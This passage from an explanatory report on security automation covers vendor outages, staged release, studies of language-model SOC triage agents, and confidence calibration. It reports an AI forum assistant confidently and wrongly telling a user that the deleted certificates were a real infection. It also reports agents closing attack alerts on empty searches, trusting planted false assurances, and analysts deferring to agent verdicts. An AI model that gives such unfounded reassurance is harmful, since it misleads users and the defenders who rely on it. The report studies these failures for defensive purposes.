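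An automated test detected the problem at 11:31 UTC, three minutes after the first errors reached customers. For the next hour and a half, the team investigated an affected storage service. The team wasn't confident that the feature file was the cause until about 13:37. Engineers then stopped the system from making new files and restored an old one, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. The last services recovered at 17:06.

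Cloudflare's own security systems kept staff from reaching the tools they needed for the repair, according to the company's *Code Orange* (2026), which covers its resilience work after the outage. Many customers also couldn't log in to change their settings, because the login page used a Cloudflare product to distinguish people from bots, and that product was down.

### Microsoft Defender, April and May 2026

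Windows uses a list of root certificates to decide which other certificates to trust. Companies such as DigiCert issue certificates to websites and software makers. If one of DigiCert's root certificates is missing from the list, Windows may treat genuine websites and programs as untrustworthy.

On 30 April 2026, Microsoft released an update to Defender that added a detection for malware called "Cerdigent". The detection matched two genuine DigiCert root certificates, DigiCert Assured ID Root CA and DigiCert Trusted Root G4 (*Microsoft Defender mistakenly flags DigiCert Root Certificates as malware*, 2026). On some machines, Defender then removed certificates from the list of trusted roots. In a Microsoft forum post, *'Cerdigent' high-severity malware was detected*, Hussain (2026) shared a log that shows Defender deleting two certificate entries and recording a successful quarantine.

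Attackers had broken into DigiCert's support systems earlier that month. SecurityWeek reports that they sent support staff malware disguised as a screenshot, then obtained certificates for signing software. DigiCert found one infected machine within a day but did not find the other until 14 April. It blamed the delay on faulty security software, which meant telemetry was missing. Some of the certificates were used to sign real malware.

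Researchers guessed that Microsoft had written the new detection in response to the theft, but iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* (2026) notes that Microsoft hadn't explained the detection and that the root certificates weren't involved in the theft. The timing is odd too. The security researcher Florian Roth pointed out that the last of the stolen certificates to be cancelled dated from 17 April, more than ten days before the detection appeared.

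Users had to work out for themselves whether they had been hacked. SC Media reports that some reinstalled their operating systems. Others asked on Microsoft's forum, where Hussain got an AI-generated answer within 20 seconds. It wrongly stated that the deletions were expected, that Defender had removed a real infection and that no further repair was necessary. Its only evidence of an infection was Defender's alert, so it repeated Defender's mistake in more detail.

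About 45 minutes after Hussain's question, another user compared the certificate's digital fingerprint with the list on DigiCert's website and found that the certificate was genuine. A Microsoft moderator confirmed this the next day. Five people marked the moderator's answer as helpful, the same number as for the AI's answer.

The repair was easy by comparison. On 3 May at 11:33 UTC, Sandlund (2026) asked in *Trojan:Win32/Cerdigent.A!dha* whether the alert was a false positive. By 15:14, a volunteer moderator was telling users to install a new update that fixed it. In DigiCert's statement on the incident, *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware*, Hanspal (2026) says the update should also restore any missing certificates automatically. The fix came within four hours of Sandlund's question, but three days after the release of the detection.

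### Crashes and wrong verdicts

| | CrowdStrike, 2024 | Cloudflare, 2025 | Defender, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted input | New detection patterns | Automatically built feature file | New malware detection |
| Missing check | Whether the sensor supplied every field a pattern used | Whether the file was usable before the software loaded it | Whether the detection matched certificates that Windows needs |
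| Speed of spread | 8.5 million devices in 78 minutes | Whole network within minutes | Unclear; released on 30 April, many reports on 3 May |
| Time to repair | 78 minutes to withdraw the update, about ten days until sensor numbers were normal | 3 hours for most traffic, 5½ hours for everything | About 4 hours from an early report on 3 May |
| Physical access needed | Often | No | Not for machines that could install the update |

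CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file sooner than the other two companies dealt with theirs, but its customers took the longest to recover because a machine that crashes at every start usually needs someone to fix it in person. A machine with a missing certificate still runs and can download a fix.

The incidents also differ in whether the tool made a detection error. CrowdStrike's sensor crashed before it could classify anything as malicious or benign, so the crash was neither a false positive nor a false negative and wouldn't affect the product's measured precision or recall. A higher threshold for automatic action or a limit on how many computers the software may isolate wouldn't have helped, because the sensor wasn't isolating anything.

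Defender's failure was a detection error: the software worked as designed but misclassified two certificates. McAfee's 2010 update was also a detection error, as was a smaller incident on 2 September 2026, when Defender for Office 365 blocked links to Google search results in emails and Teams messages. The blocking lasted about seven and a half hours, according to TechSpot (2026), and Microsoft blamed inaccurate behaviour in its threat detection.

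Cloudflare had both kinds of failure on the same day. Its newer system crashed, while an older one that some customers still used kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers with rules to block bots would have blocked large numbers of real visitors, while those who didn't use the scores noticed nothing. The older system needed a way to report that it had no score. Without one, the blocking rules treated a missing score as a sign of a bot, much as an empty search result can be misread as "no threats found".

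These two kinds of failure require different tests. Running an update on a few test machines will quickly reveal a crash, but it may not reveal a wrong verdict, because the machines stay up and the dashboard shows that the software has caught some malware. To find wrong verdicts, the vendor has to run new detections against a large collection of files and settings that it knows are harmless. That collection should include the root certificates that come with Windows.

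### Would human approval have prevented these failures?

Human approval, often proposed as the remedy for automation that goes wrong, would probably have done little good at CrowdStrike. Someone could have reviewed every pattern, since 10 to 12 a day at ten minutes each would take about two hours. But the reviewer would have seen a pattern that had passed validation and belonged to a type that had already worked four times. To find the fault, the reviewer would have had to compare the type's definition with the sensor's code and count the fields in each.

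Requiring customers to approve the update could have protected them by delaying it. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within two hours, so an organisation that held it back for that long would have avoided the outage even if nobody there had looked at it.

At Cloudflare, it was never practical for a person to approve each feature file, because the system builds 288 a day. People had chosen to make the permission change, and a reviewer would have seen a reasonable security improvement. The change was dangerous because a query elsewhere depended on the old permissions. Someone who knew that query well might have objected, but a reviewer of database permissions would have had no particular reason to think of the bot detector.

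A second Cloudflare outage, on 5 December 2025, is a better test because staff deliberately made the change that caused it. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers were protecting customers from a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. An internal testing tool didn't work with the new protection, so they switched the tool off, following a written procedure that had worked several times before. This time, doing so triggered a bug that had been in the code for years. The change reached the whole network within a minute and, for about 25 minutes, broke sites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

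The Defender incident is the best argument for human approval. If the software had needed permission to delete a root certificate, a careful analyst could have looked up its fingerprint, as the forum user did. The alerts would still have been wrong, but the certificates would have stayed in place while people argued about the alerts. However, the analyst would also have seen a severe alert from a trusted product, and some users believed that alert strongly enough to reinstall Windows. Approval would have prevented the deletions in only some organisations.

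Automating a manual process can introduce faults that the manual version didn't have. Cloudflare had been removing customers' own internet addresses from its service by hand. It considered such manual steps risky, so it tried to automate this one as part of its work to prevent outages. Cloudflare (2026) reports that the attempt caused an outage on 20 February 2026. Automation that replaces a manual step therefore needs as much testing as any other change.

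### Validation, staged release and fallback

Vendors mostly rely on three automatic safeguards. Validation tests an update before release, staged release sends it to a few machines first, and fallback returns a machine to an earlier version if the new one fails.

CrowdStrike validated the new patterns against a description of the sensor. Loading them into a real sensor with data that exercised the 21st field would have exposed the mismatch. Cloudflare's 200-feature limit also served as a check, but it ran on the live network, and the software simply crashed when a file exceeded it. Cloudflare now plans to check files from its own systems as strictly as files from outside.

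Staged release limits the damage even if nobody has foreseen the fault. If CrowdStrike had first sent the July update to 1% of the machines that eventually crashed, and waited, the update would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. That is still a lot, so the first stage should be much smaller and include the vendor's own machines.

A small first stage can miss rare problems. If an update breaks one machine in 10,000, a first stage of 1,000 machines has only about a 10% chance of including one that breaks. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 machines. The CrowdStrike and Defender faults weren't that rare. Notebookcheck describes the two DigiCert certificates as present on virtually every Windows machine, so even a few test computers should have raised the alert.

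People or software must also monitor each stage for signs of a faulty update. CrowdStrike now looks for crashes, slow performance and sudden increases in false positives. A sudden increase in detections could also mean a real outbreak, but if thousands of machines report the same file on the same morning, and that file has been on all of them for years, a faulty new detection rule is the more likely explanation.

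Cloudflare's permission change shows how a staged release can fail. Engineers introduced the change gradually, but the bad feature files it produced went to the whole network at once. The gradual introduction protected the database but made the outage harder to diagnose. Cloudflare has since built a system that releases configuration changes in stages, monitors the network's health and automatically reverses a change if problems appear. It says the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. This is plausible, but it is the company's own prediction about its fix.

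Fallback is the least disruptive of the three for data that changes often. If Cloudflare's software had kept the previous feature file, the bot detector would have been a few minutes out of date and customers would probably not have noticed. Cloudflare has now adopted this policy, which it calls "fail stale". *One Year Later* describes a similar feature that CrowdStrike has added for the worst case, in which the sensor detects repeated crashes and moves the computer into a safe mode. This should reduce the number of machines that need an in-person visit.

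When there is no good earlier version to return to, the software must either let traffic through unchecked (failing open) or block it (failing closed). Cloudflare chose to fail open for its bot detector, since a few extra bots do less harm than an unreachable website. Failing open can be much worse for a device that guards sensitive data, as it was at Equifax. An attacker who learns to crash a detector that fails open can also get past it. Failing open is therefore reasonable only if it immediately raises an alert that people will act on.

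### The cost of releasing more slowly

The main objection to releasing updates in stages is that attacks continue in the meantime. While an update is on only its first thousand machines, every other customer lacks the new protection. Cloudflare made this argument in its report on the November outage, calling it critical to send out the feature file frequently and rapidly because attackers change tactics quickly.

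How much a delay matters depends on how long customers have already been exposed. Suppose a vendor takes three days to notice a new attack and write a detection for it. Adding four hours for a staged release lengthens the exposure from 72 hours to 76, or about 6%. If the vendor has a detection ready two hours after the attack begins, the same four hours triple the exposure. Very short breakout times don't show whether the delay is acceptable, because they don't measure how soon customers will face a new technique that only the latest update can detect.

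Vendors have mostly kept updating frequently but stopped sending each update to everyone at once. SecurityWeek reports that CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told Congress the company now releases patterns to progressively larger groups of customers and can reverse them if problems appear. A month after the November outage, Cloudflare concluded that near-instant changes are often useful but rarely necessary. It now updates some services for its free customers first and updates its most critical services more slowly.

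A vendor could also keep a faster route for emergencies, but staff will use it for ordinary changes unless something prevents them. This happened in Cloudflare's December outage. Cloudflare was releasing its urgent change, the protection against the React flaw, through its gradual system. It broke the network by switching off an internal testing tool. That change could have waited, but it went through the instant system because that was how the switch worked.

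Giving customers control over updates also has a drawback. Each customer is safer if others install an update first, but if everyone waits, the vendor learns nothing from the delay. Some customers have to run the update early, and at Cloudflare these include non-paying customers.

An organisation that can choose when it installs updates should do so in stages, for example on some of the IT department's laptops first, then on other staff's computers, and on its directory servers last. The first group should run the same software as the rest of the company, or faults that depend on that software won't appear until later stages. At least one directory server should be updated later than the others, so that a bad update can't stop all of them at once.

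## How language-model agents decide which alerts to close

When an agent wrongly closes an alert, staff see no sign of the mistake. Researchers therefore test language-model agents mostly on past or simulated alerts, where they already know which ones came from an attack.

An agent starts with the text of one alert, which typically gives the rule's name, the machine, the time and the log line that matched. It searches the logs and interprets the results until it closes the alert as harmless or escalates it to an analyst. The agent chooses which searches to run and when to stop, so it can search in the wrong place or stop too early. It can also misread what it finds.

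### Five methods on the same alerts

The most detailed study of these errors is *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, by Saimon Tsegai of Virginia Tech and three colleagues. They built a test called ALERT-BENCH by replaying four days of logs from a public dataset through a working SIEM, whose rules raised the alerts. The dataset's labels, hidden from the agents, show which alerts an attack caused. The sample has 1,247 alerts, 225 of them attack-related. For each alert, an agent could retrieve other alerts, search events by username or address, count alerts and look for unusual patterns.

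The researchers compared five common ways of organising an agent's work, all with the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

| Method | How it works | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---:|
| Direct prompt | Runs up to three queries, then gives a verdict | 40.4% |
| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next query, up to five | About half |
| Self-consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict | 54.2% |
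| Self-refine | Investigates, criticises its own verdict and revises it | About half |
| Chain of verification | Investigates, writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 70.2% |

The direct prompt, the simplest method, did best. Chain of verification processed more than six times as much text per alert and missed the most attacks. Self-consistency must have missed more than half of the attack-related alerts, because it sent only 8.5% of all alerts to analysts and 18% were attack-related.

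For most of the attack alerts, the logs contained evidence that the model could find. Of the 225 attack alerts, 199 were escalated by at least one of the five methods, all of which used the same model and the same logs.

### Closing an alert because a search found nothing

ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, but only 30.3% when at least one search returned a record. Four of the five methods closed at least 88% of attack alerts when their searches returned no records.

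In this test, an empty search was not a good reason to close an alert, because harmless alerts did not produce empty searches more often than attacks did. Across the five methods, agents closed 1,148 alerts after retrieving no records, and 211 of those (18%) were attack-related, the same share as in the whole sample. The habit of closing alerts after an empty search is easy to overlook because it gives the right answer 82% of the time, and it would be right almost always on a real queue, where attacks are much rarer.

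Searching more often made ReAct less likely to escalate attacks. It escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its queries came back empty, and 11.9% when two did. The direct prompt ran fewer queries, so it had fewer chances to get an empty result. On the 120 attack alerts for which both methods found records, they performed similarly, with the direct prompt escalating 85 and ReAct 79. Some attacks may leave few traces and be hard for any method to identify, which would explain part of the pattern.

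ReAct also gathered less evidence before closing an alert (0.92 successful searches on average) than before escalating one (1.24). A careful analyst would do the opposite, because another analyst will review an escalated alert but probably not a closed one.

### When an agent reviews its own verdict

Asking a model to check its work, a popular and easy safeguard, made its verdicts less accurate here. The self-refine agent changed 95 verdicts on review, correcting 16 wrong ones but making 79 right ones wrong. Chain of verification corrected 25 and made 132 right ones wrong.

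Before its review, the self-refine agent was wrong on about 9% of alerts, so about 9% of random changes to its verdicts would have corrected an error and the rest would have introduced one. Of the changes it made during the review, 17% were corrections, only slightly better than chance. In 74 of the 95 cases, the agent had retrieved no new records and was reinterpreting evidence it already had.

Self-refine increased false escalations from 8 to 65, while chain of verification cut the number of attack alerts the agent caught from 121 to 67. A team therefore can't assume that adding a review step will at least make the agent more cautious.

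### A proposal, a challenger and a judge

Tsegai and colleagues then designed their own system, AIDA, which divides the work among several agents. One agent, the investigator, can request up to five searches. It must then propose in writing that the alert is an attack or harmless, citing the supporting records. An ordinary program runs the searches and stores the results in a log that no agent can overwrite. The program also records whether a search failed or ran properly and found nothing.

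A challenger reads the proposal and the records but not the investigator's reasoning, so that it doesn't inherit the same assumptions. It can point to records that contradict the proposal or name evidence that is still missing. A judge then decides the case or orders another round, up to a limit of three. The judge may escalate an alert if there is concrete evidence of malicious activity. The standard for closing an alert is higher. The judge needs either positive evidence of a harmless explanation or an investigation thorough enough to justify closure, and an empty search is not sufficient.

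In one case, the investigator found seven successful logins to an email account from one internal address within three minutes and proposed, with a stated confidence of 95%, that this was an attack. The challenger noted that there were no failed logins and none from outside, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The judge correctly closed the alert. But an intruder who already has the password and controls a machine on the network would also log in without a failed attempt. At the Illinois centre, all four successful attacks that the monitoring tool missed involved compromised accounts, so this reasoning would sometimes close an alert about a real attack.

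AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%, and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. It took an average of 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents per alert.

The challenger and the judge are the most distinctive part of the design, but they didn't cause the fall in missed attacks. The judge overruled the investigator 31 times, each time to close a harmless alert that the investigator had proposed to escalate, so it never caught an attack that the investigator had missed. In a smaller comparison on 300 alerts, the investigator alone and the full system each caught 50 of 54 attack alerts. Adding the other two agents reduced false escalations from five to one, but the system processed more than five times as much text.

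The improvement in catching attacks must therefore have come mainly from how the investigator worked. Its instructions treat closing an alert as the riskier decision and tell it to try other search terms when a search finds little. They also warn that the alert may be the only evidence of a scan. A team with a small budget could try instructions like these before paying for a challenger and a judge. But Tsegai and colleagues tuned the instructions on 170 other alerts from the same attack scenario, so the gain may be smaller on unfamiliar attacks.

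### Almost all the attacks were scans

Of the 225 attack alerts in the main test, 220 came from an attacker scanning a website, either by guessing the names of its folders or by looking for weaknesses in WordPress, a common program for running websites. Both kinds of scanning cause a web server to return errors, and two SIEM rules about such errors produced all 220 alerts. Neither rule produced any harmless alerts in the sample.

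A one-line playbook that escalated everything from those two rules would have caught 220 attack alerts with no false escalations, a better result than AIDA's. Nobody could have known this in advance, and on a busy public website ordinary visitors set off the same errors whenever they follow a broken link. But the test rarely required an agent to tell an attack from a harmless alert of the same kind, which is the hard part of triage. One common rule, about encrypted connections, did produce both, with 3 attack alerts and 273 harmless ones. AIDA missed all three service-scanning alerts, apparently these same three, and one of the two alerts about an intruder gaining administrator rights.

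A second scenario had more varied attacks, including password cracking and data theft, but only 20 of its 337 alerts came from attacks. AIDA caught 19 of them and wrongly escalated two harmless alerts. With so few attack alerts, its true detection rate there could be from about 76% to 99%. Both scenarios also come from the same family of simulated data.

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the division of roles. In the 300-alert comparison, AIDA did as well with Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that anyone can download, as with GPT-4.1. With the older Llama 3.1 8B, it caught only 5 of 54 attack alerts. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so the 40.4% miss rate is a poor estimate for current models. The newer Gemini 4 wrongly closed a much smaller share of attacks in Canale's simulation, although the two tests differ.

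In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 25 investigations from training sites for junior analysts, and also found large differences between them. Claude 4.5 Sonnet correctly answered an average of 82% of the questions in each investigation, compared with 58% for the older GPT-4o, but it answered every question correctly in only 8 of the 25. Its mistakes often led to others, because an agent that fails to extract a malicious file cannot answer later questions about it.

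### What 12 false escalations become in a real queue

AIDA escalated about 230 alerts in the main test, 218 of which were attacks. The other 12 or so were harmless, which is about 1.2% of the 1,022 harmless alerts. Its precision was as high as 95% only because attacks were so common in the sample.

Suppose one alert in 1,000 is attack-related. Out of 100,000 alerts, 100 would be real, and AIDA would catch about 97 of them. It would also escalate 1.2% of the other 99,900, or roughly 1,170, so only about 8% of its 1,270 or so escalations would be real.

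This would still save analysts a great deal of work. At the same error rate, the model would escalate about 160 of the 13,764 alerts left each day at the Illinois centre, at a cost of about $1,500 a day. Analysts would need about 13 hours to review them at five minutes each. An 8% chance of an attack easily justifies five minutes of an analyst's time, but it is far below the 40% threshold for automatically isolating the directory server in the earlier example.

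The 1.2% figure is uncertain because more than 40% of the harmless alerts were successful logins to one email system, and another organisation's harmless alerts could be much harder to recognise.

### False assurances and false alarms

Agents also read the conclusions of other tools, which can be alarms, such as a report that a file is suspicious, or assurances, such as a note that a scan found no malware. An agent that accepts false assurances will close alerts it should escalate.

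*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested how models that review code for security flaws treat the two. The study is only indirect evidence about a SOC because it did not test alert triage, but code review has the advantage that the model can check every claim against the code it is given.

The researchers took 916 pairs of functions, each a vulnerable version and its repaired version. A program wrote notes on what each function checks, such as whether a number is within its allowed range, and the researchers falsified some of them. In notes on vulnerable functions, they claimed that the missing check was present and cited a line that did not contain it (a false assurance). In notes on repaired functions, they claimed that the new check was missing (a false alarm). They compared each false note with true notes about the same operations, so that only the truth of the notes differed. In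 total, they ran 16,572 reviews with eleven model configurations.

False assurances lowered the share of vulnerabilities that the model deepseek-chat found from 75% to 64%. In a follow-up with seven new models, four did significantly worse, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and they sometimes improved it because the model went to the line in question and found the check there.

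In an ordinary review, Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it directly to check each claim, it refuted 79% of the claims in false alarms and 76% of those in false assurances. So it could recognise most false assurances, but it usually didn't check them unless asked.

Rewording the assurances as claims to verify seemed to solve the problem at first, with a gain of 18 points, but on new functions the gain was less than half as large and no longer statistically significant. It worked better to add a separate step, in which one call to the model checks each note against the code and the reviewing model is then shown which notes the code contradicts. On functions set aside for a final test, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. For a second model, qwen-plus, the gain was 6 points and not statistically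 significant.

AIDA's results suggest the same pattern. Its judge corrected 31 of the investigator's roughly 43 wrong proposals to escalate, but none of its seven wrong proposals to close. Seven cases are too few to prove anything, and three of them had log lines identical to harmless ones. If the pattern carries over to triage, agents will examine the alert more critically than the reassuring note that leads them to close it, and an attacker could exploit this by planting a false explanation.

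### Vendors' tests of their own agents

Companies that build triage agents have published several encouraging test results, but have left out some important numbers.

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) divides triage among agents that choose a type of investigation, gather evidence and write the verdict. Four of the paper's seven authors work for Fluency Security, a vendor. On investigations from working SOCs, the system raised the F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) for alerts that needed action from 0.66 with a single agent to 0.78. The reported false-positive rate fell from 24.9% to 14.2%, but the median time per alert rose from 45 seconds to 152.

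Wei and colleagues list recall among their measures but don't report it. CORTEX's F1 score of 0.78 is compatible with any recall from 64% to 100%, so it may have closed anywhere from none to 36% of the alerts that needed action.

In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) tested Amazon Web Services' own agent on 794 cases created by re-enacting past incidents in cloud accounts. The agent missed 14 of 475 attacks, or 3%, and escalated 85 of 319 harmless cases, or 27%. (The paper's breakdown by type of attack implies about 100 false escalations, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) If one alert in 1,000 were an attack and these error rates held, about 0.4% of the agent's escalations would be real attacks. The harmless cases were designed to look suspicious, so the agent would probably do better on ordinary alerts.

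The agent also found only 42% of the new evidence that Amazon's engineers expected from a thorough investigation of a real attack. Like the analysts in Moosmann's exercise, it was better at reaching the right verdict than at supporting it.

Baidu's *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) comes closest to live use. It used past alerts from a large company's SOC. The system writes triage instructions, tests them on 100 past alerts and revises them until the agent misses none of the threats among those alerts. If no version succeeds, all the alerts go to people. The researchers then tested the instructions on 150 later alerts of each type. The last column below is calculated from their accuracy figures.

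| Type of alert | Threats among the later alerts | Threats caught | Harmless alerts closed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Phishing | 66 | 100% | 34% |
| Suspicious program on a computer | 60 | 81% | 76% |
| Theft of password hashes | 19 | 100% | 47% |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 5 | 100% | 98% |

The agent caught every threat of all four types in the earlier alerts but missed about 12 of 60 threats in new alerts about suspicious programs. A perfect record on 100 past alerts is therefore weak evidence that an agent is ready to close new ones. For phishing, it stayed safe by escalating most of the harmless alerts, which saves analysts less work. The best-looking result, in the last row, is based on only five threats.

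The labels are also the analysts' own decisions, so if an analyst wrongly closed an alert about a real attack and the agent did the same, Chen and colleagues would count the agent as correct.

Some tests are too small or too easy to support any conclusion about real use. Lazer and colleagues tested a prototype language-model agent on six invented alerts, four of which represented real threats. The agent had a recall of 1.00, against 0.75 for fixed rules, a difference of one alert. An agent that catches four out of four could still have a true recall as low as 40%. GPT-5-mini scored 100% in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026), but the attacks were simple, such as repeated password guessing.

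### Analysts working with an agent

Microsoft sells an agent that sorts the suspicious emails employees report and closes those it judges harmless. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested the agent for Microsoft with 167 professional analysts, who each classified 25 emails. One group worked without the agent. A second group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and the emails it judged malicious came first in the queue. A third group saw the emails in the same order but did not know an agent had chosen it.

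With the agent, analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. About 83% of that gain came from not having to read the emails the agent closed. The 6.5 figure assumes the agent makes no mistakes, as it made none on the 93 emails in the trial. According to Bono, the agent's precision and recall were about 80% in Microsoft's larger internal measurements. With those error rates and more malicious emails in the queue, the figure was 3.1.

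A recall of 80% means that the agent closes one malicious email in five before anyone sees it. Analysts then recognised 88% of the malicious emails it passed on, so the two together would catch about 70%. Analysts without the agent caught 79%. After an adjustment for experience, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant. Bono concludes from this that the productivity gain does not reduce protection. The trial was too small to establish that, since its results are also compatible with a loss of roughly 15 points.

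To see whether analysts would catch the agent's mistakes, Bono planted malicious emails with false "harmless" verdicts. Analysts who saw the verdicts missed 46% of these emails, compared with 17% for analysts working without the agent. Bono argues that there is little point in showing analysts the emails the agent would close, because they tend to agree with it. But analysts who saw no verdict missed far fewer of the planted emails, so a team could keep much of the benefit of human review by having analysts judge a sample of the closed emails before seeing the agent's verdicts.

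## Checking whether a confidence score can be trusted

The cost rule for automatic action uses p, the probability that an alert is real. Many triage tools give each verdict a score that could serve as p, but a score of 0.99 does not necessarily mean that the tool is right 99 times in 100. Engineers train a classifier mainly to score attacks higher than harmless activity, and it can rank alerts well even if all its scores are too high. There is even less reason to trust a language model's stated confidence, because the model generates that number in the same way as the rest of its text.

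One confident mistake is little evidence that a tool's confidence scores are unreliable. AIDA's investigator once gave a wrong verdict with 95% confidence, but a tool with accurate scores should still be wrong on one in 20 such verdicts. A team can only judge the scores by checking them against many past decisions.

### Comparing scores with outcomes

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the system is right. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, give a formal definition. A system is perfectly calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1:

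P(the answer is correct | the confidence is p) = p

Of all the answers with a confidence of 0.8, for example, 80% should be correct.

Suppose a tool's score is meant to be the probability of an attack, and a team has 1,000 past alerts that analysts investigated thoroughly. Exact scores rarely repeat, so the team has to group alerts with similar scores.

| Score | Alerts | Average score | Share that were attacks | Gap |
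|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Below 0.2 | 600 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 200 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 120 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Above 0.9 | 80 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.27 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of alerts in each group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average score in group b − share of attacks in group b|

Here n_b is the number of alerts in group b and N is the total. For this table, ECE is 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.12 × 0.30 + 0.08 × 0.27, or about 0.12. A perfectly calibrated tool would have an ECE of 0. The formula uses the size of each gap but not its sign, so you can't tell from ECE alone whether scores are too high or too low.

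These scores are off by 12 percentage points on average, but by 27 points in the top group, which is most likely to trigger an automatic action. Isolating the industrial controller in the earlier example required a p above 89%. A score of 0.97 appears to meet that threshold, but the actual share is 70%, which is below it.

On a real queue, ECE can hide overconfidence in the top group. If the team added 99,000 harmless alerts with an average score of 0.001, ECE would fall to about 0.002, but the top group would be just as overconfident. A team deciding whether to automate action should look at that group instead of ECE.

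That group also has to be large enough. With 56 attacks among 80 alerts, the true share of attacks could be anywhere from about 59% to 79%. Checking a confidence score of 99% takes several hundred alerts.

How the sample is chosen matters as much as its size. Analysts mostly investigate the cases a tool escalates, so few of their everyday verdicts cover cases with low scores. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) similarly warn in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* that if people label only the files a malware classifier finds most uncertain, those labels are a poor basis for estimating how well it performs on the rest.

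The simplest way to correct the scores in a table like this is to replace each one with the observed share of real alerts, so that the analyst sees 0.70 instead of 0.97. But a well-calibrated tool isn't necessarily useful. If one alert in 1,000 is real, a tool that gives every alert a score of 0.001 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the analyst find the real one.

### When attacks become rarer

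A calibration table stays valid only while attacks are about as common as they were when the team made it. As an example, the table below shows the results for a million events from a detector that catches 90% of attacks and raises one false alarm per 10,000 harmless events.

| Share of events that are attacks | Attacks flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 9,000 | 99 | 98.9% |
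| 0.1% | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

The detector is the same in every row. This is Axelsson's base-rate argument, and it applies to scores as well as alarms. A vendor that tests its product on data in which 1% of events are attacks can truthfully report that 99% of its alarms are right, but a customer for whom 0.01% of events are attacks would find that more than half of the alarms are false.

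If only the base rate has changed, a team can correct the score using odds, which are the probability of an attack divided by the probability of no attack. A score of 0.99 corresponds to odds of 99 to 1. The vendor's base rate of 1% corresponds to odds of 1 to 99, while the customer's odds are 1 to 9,999, which is 101 times lower. Dividing 99 by 101 gives odds of about 0.98 to 1, so the customer should read a score of 0.99 as a just under 50% chance of an attack.

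The customer's base rate is hard to know because it includes attacks that nobody has discovered. It also changes over time within one organisation. A phishing campaign can raise it for a week, and a badly written new rule can lower it by flooding the queue with harmless alerts. A sudden change in the number of alerts is therefore a reason to recheck the scores.

### The same evidence counted twice

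Odds also make it easy to combine evidence, even when a team shouldn't. Suppose one alert in 1,000 is real, so the odds start at 1 to 999. The alert involves an address on a list of known attackers. Such addresses are 100 times as common in real attacks as in harmless alerts, so the odds rise to 100 to 999. The laptop is also running a program that reads stored passwords, which is also 100 times as common in real attacks. If the two signals are independent, the odds become 10,000 to 999, a probability of 91%.

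Now suppose the second signal is a warning about the same address from another product, and both products buy their list from the same supplier. The second warning appears whenever the first one does, so it adds no information. The odds stay at 100 to 999, a probability of 9%. Software that multiplies by 100 twice will still report 91%. An analyst who checks the records will find that both warnings are genuine, which makes the mistake hard to spot.

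Most pairs of signals fall between these extremes. To find the right multiplier for the second signal, the team should look only at alerts that already have the first. If 90% of the real attacks among them also have the second signal, compared with 30% of the harmless alerts, the multiplier is 3 and the combined probability is 23%.

An agent can count the same evidence more than once even if it does no arithmetic. One detection may appear in the EDR product, the SIEM and a ticket summary, and an agent that reads all three may treat it as three separate observations. The software can guard against this by recording where each signal came from and counting each origin once. This sometimes discards useful information, because two products with a common supplier may also have sensors of their own.

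### How classifiers age

Attackers change their malware, and ordinary software changes too, so a classifier's training data gradually stop resembling what it has to classify. Researchers call this concept drift, and for years many of their tests hid it.

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) retested two well-known malware classifiers on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. The classifiers' F1 scores were 0.91 and 0.83 when the researchers mixed the years at random, but fell to 0.58 and 0.32 when they trained the classifiers on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years. Malware comes in families of close variants, so a random split lets the classifier train on relatives of the test files, including some that are newer than the files themselves.

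An unrealistic share of malware could hide the problem again. When malware made up 90% of both the training and the test data, the two classifiers scored 0.94 and 0.96, even though the training data were older than the test data.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) checked 30 papers from leading conferences for ten machine-learning pitfalls and found at least three in every paper. In 90% of the papers, the data did not fully represent the real problem. In 73%, the model benefited to some extent from information it would not have in practice.

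Arp and colleagues also demonstrated such a flaw by training a classifier on harmless apps from Google Play and malware from Chinese app stores. One of its five strongest signs of a harmless app was a link to Google Play, so it had partly learned to recognise the store. When all the apps came from Google Play, its recall fell from 96% to 85%. Its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, so a team watching only accuracy would hardly have noticed the problem.

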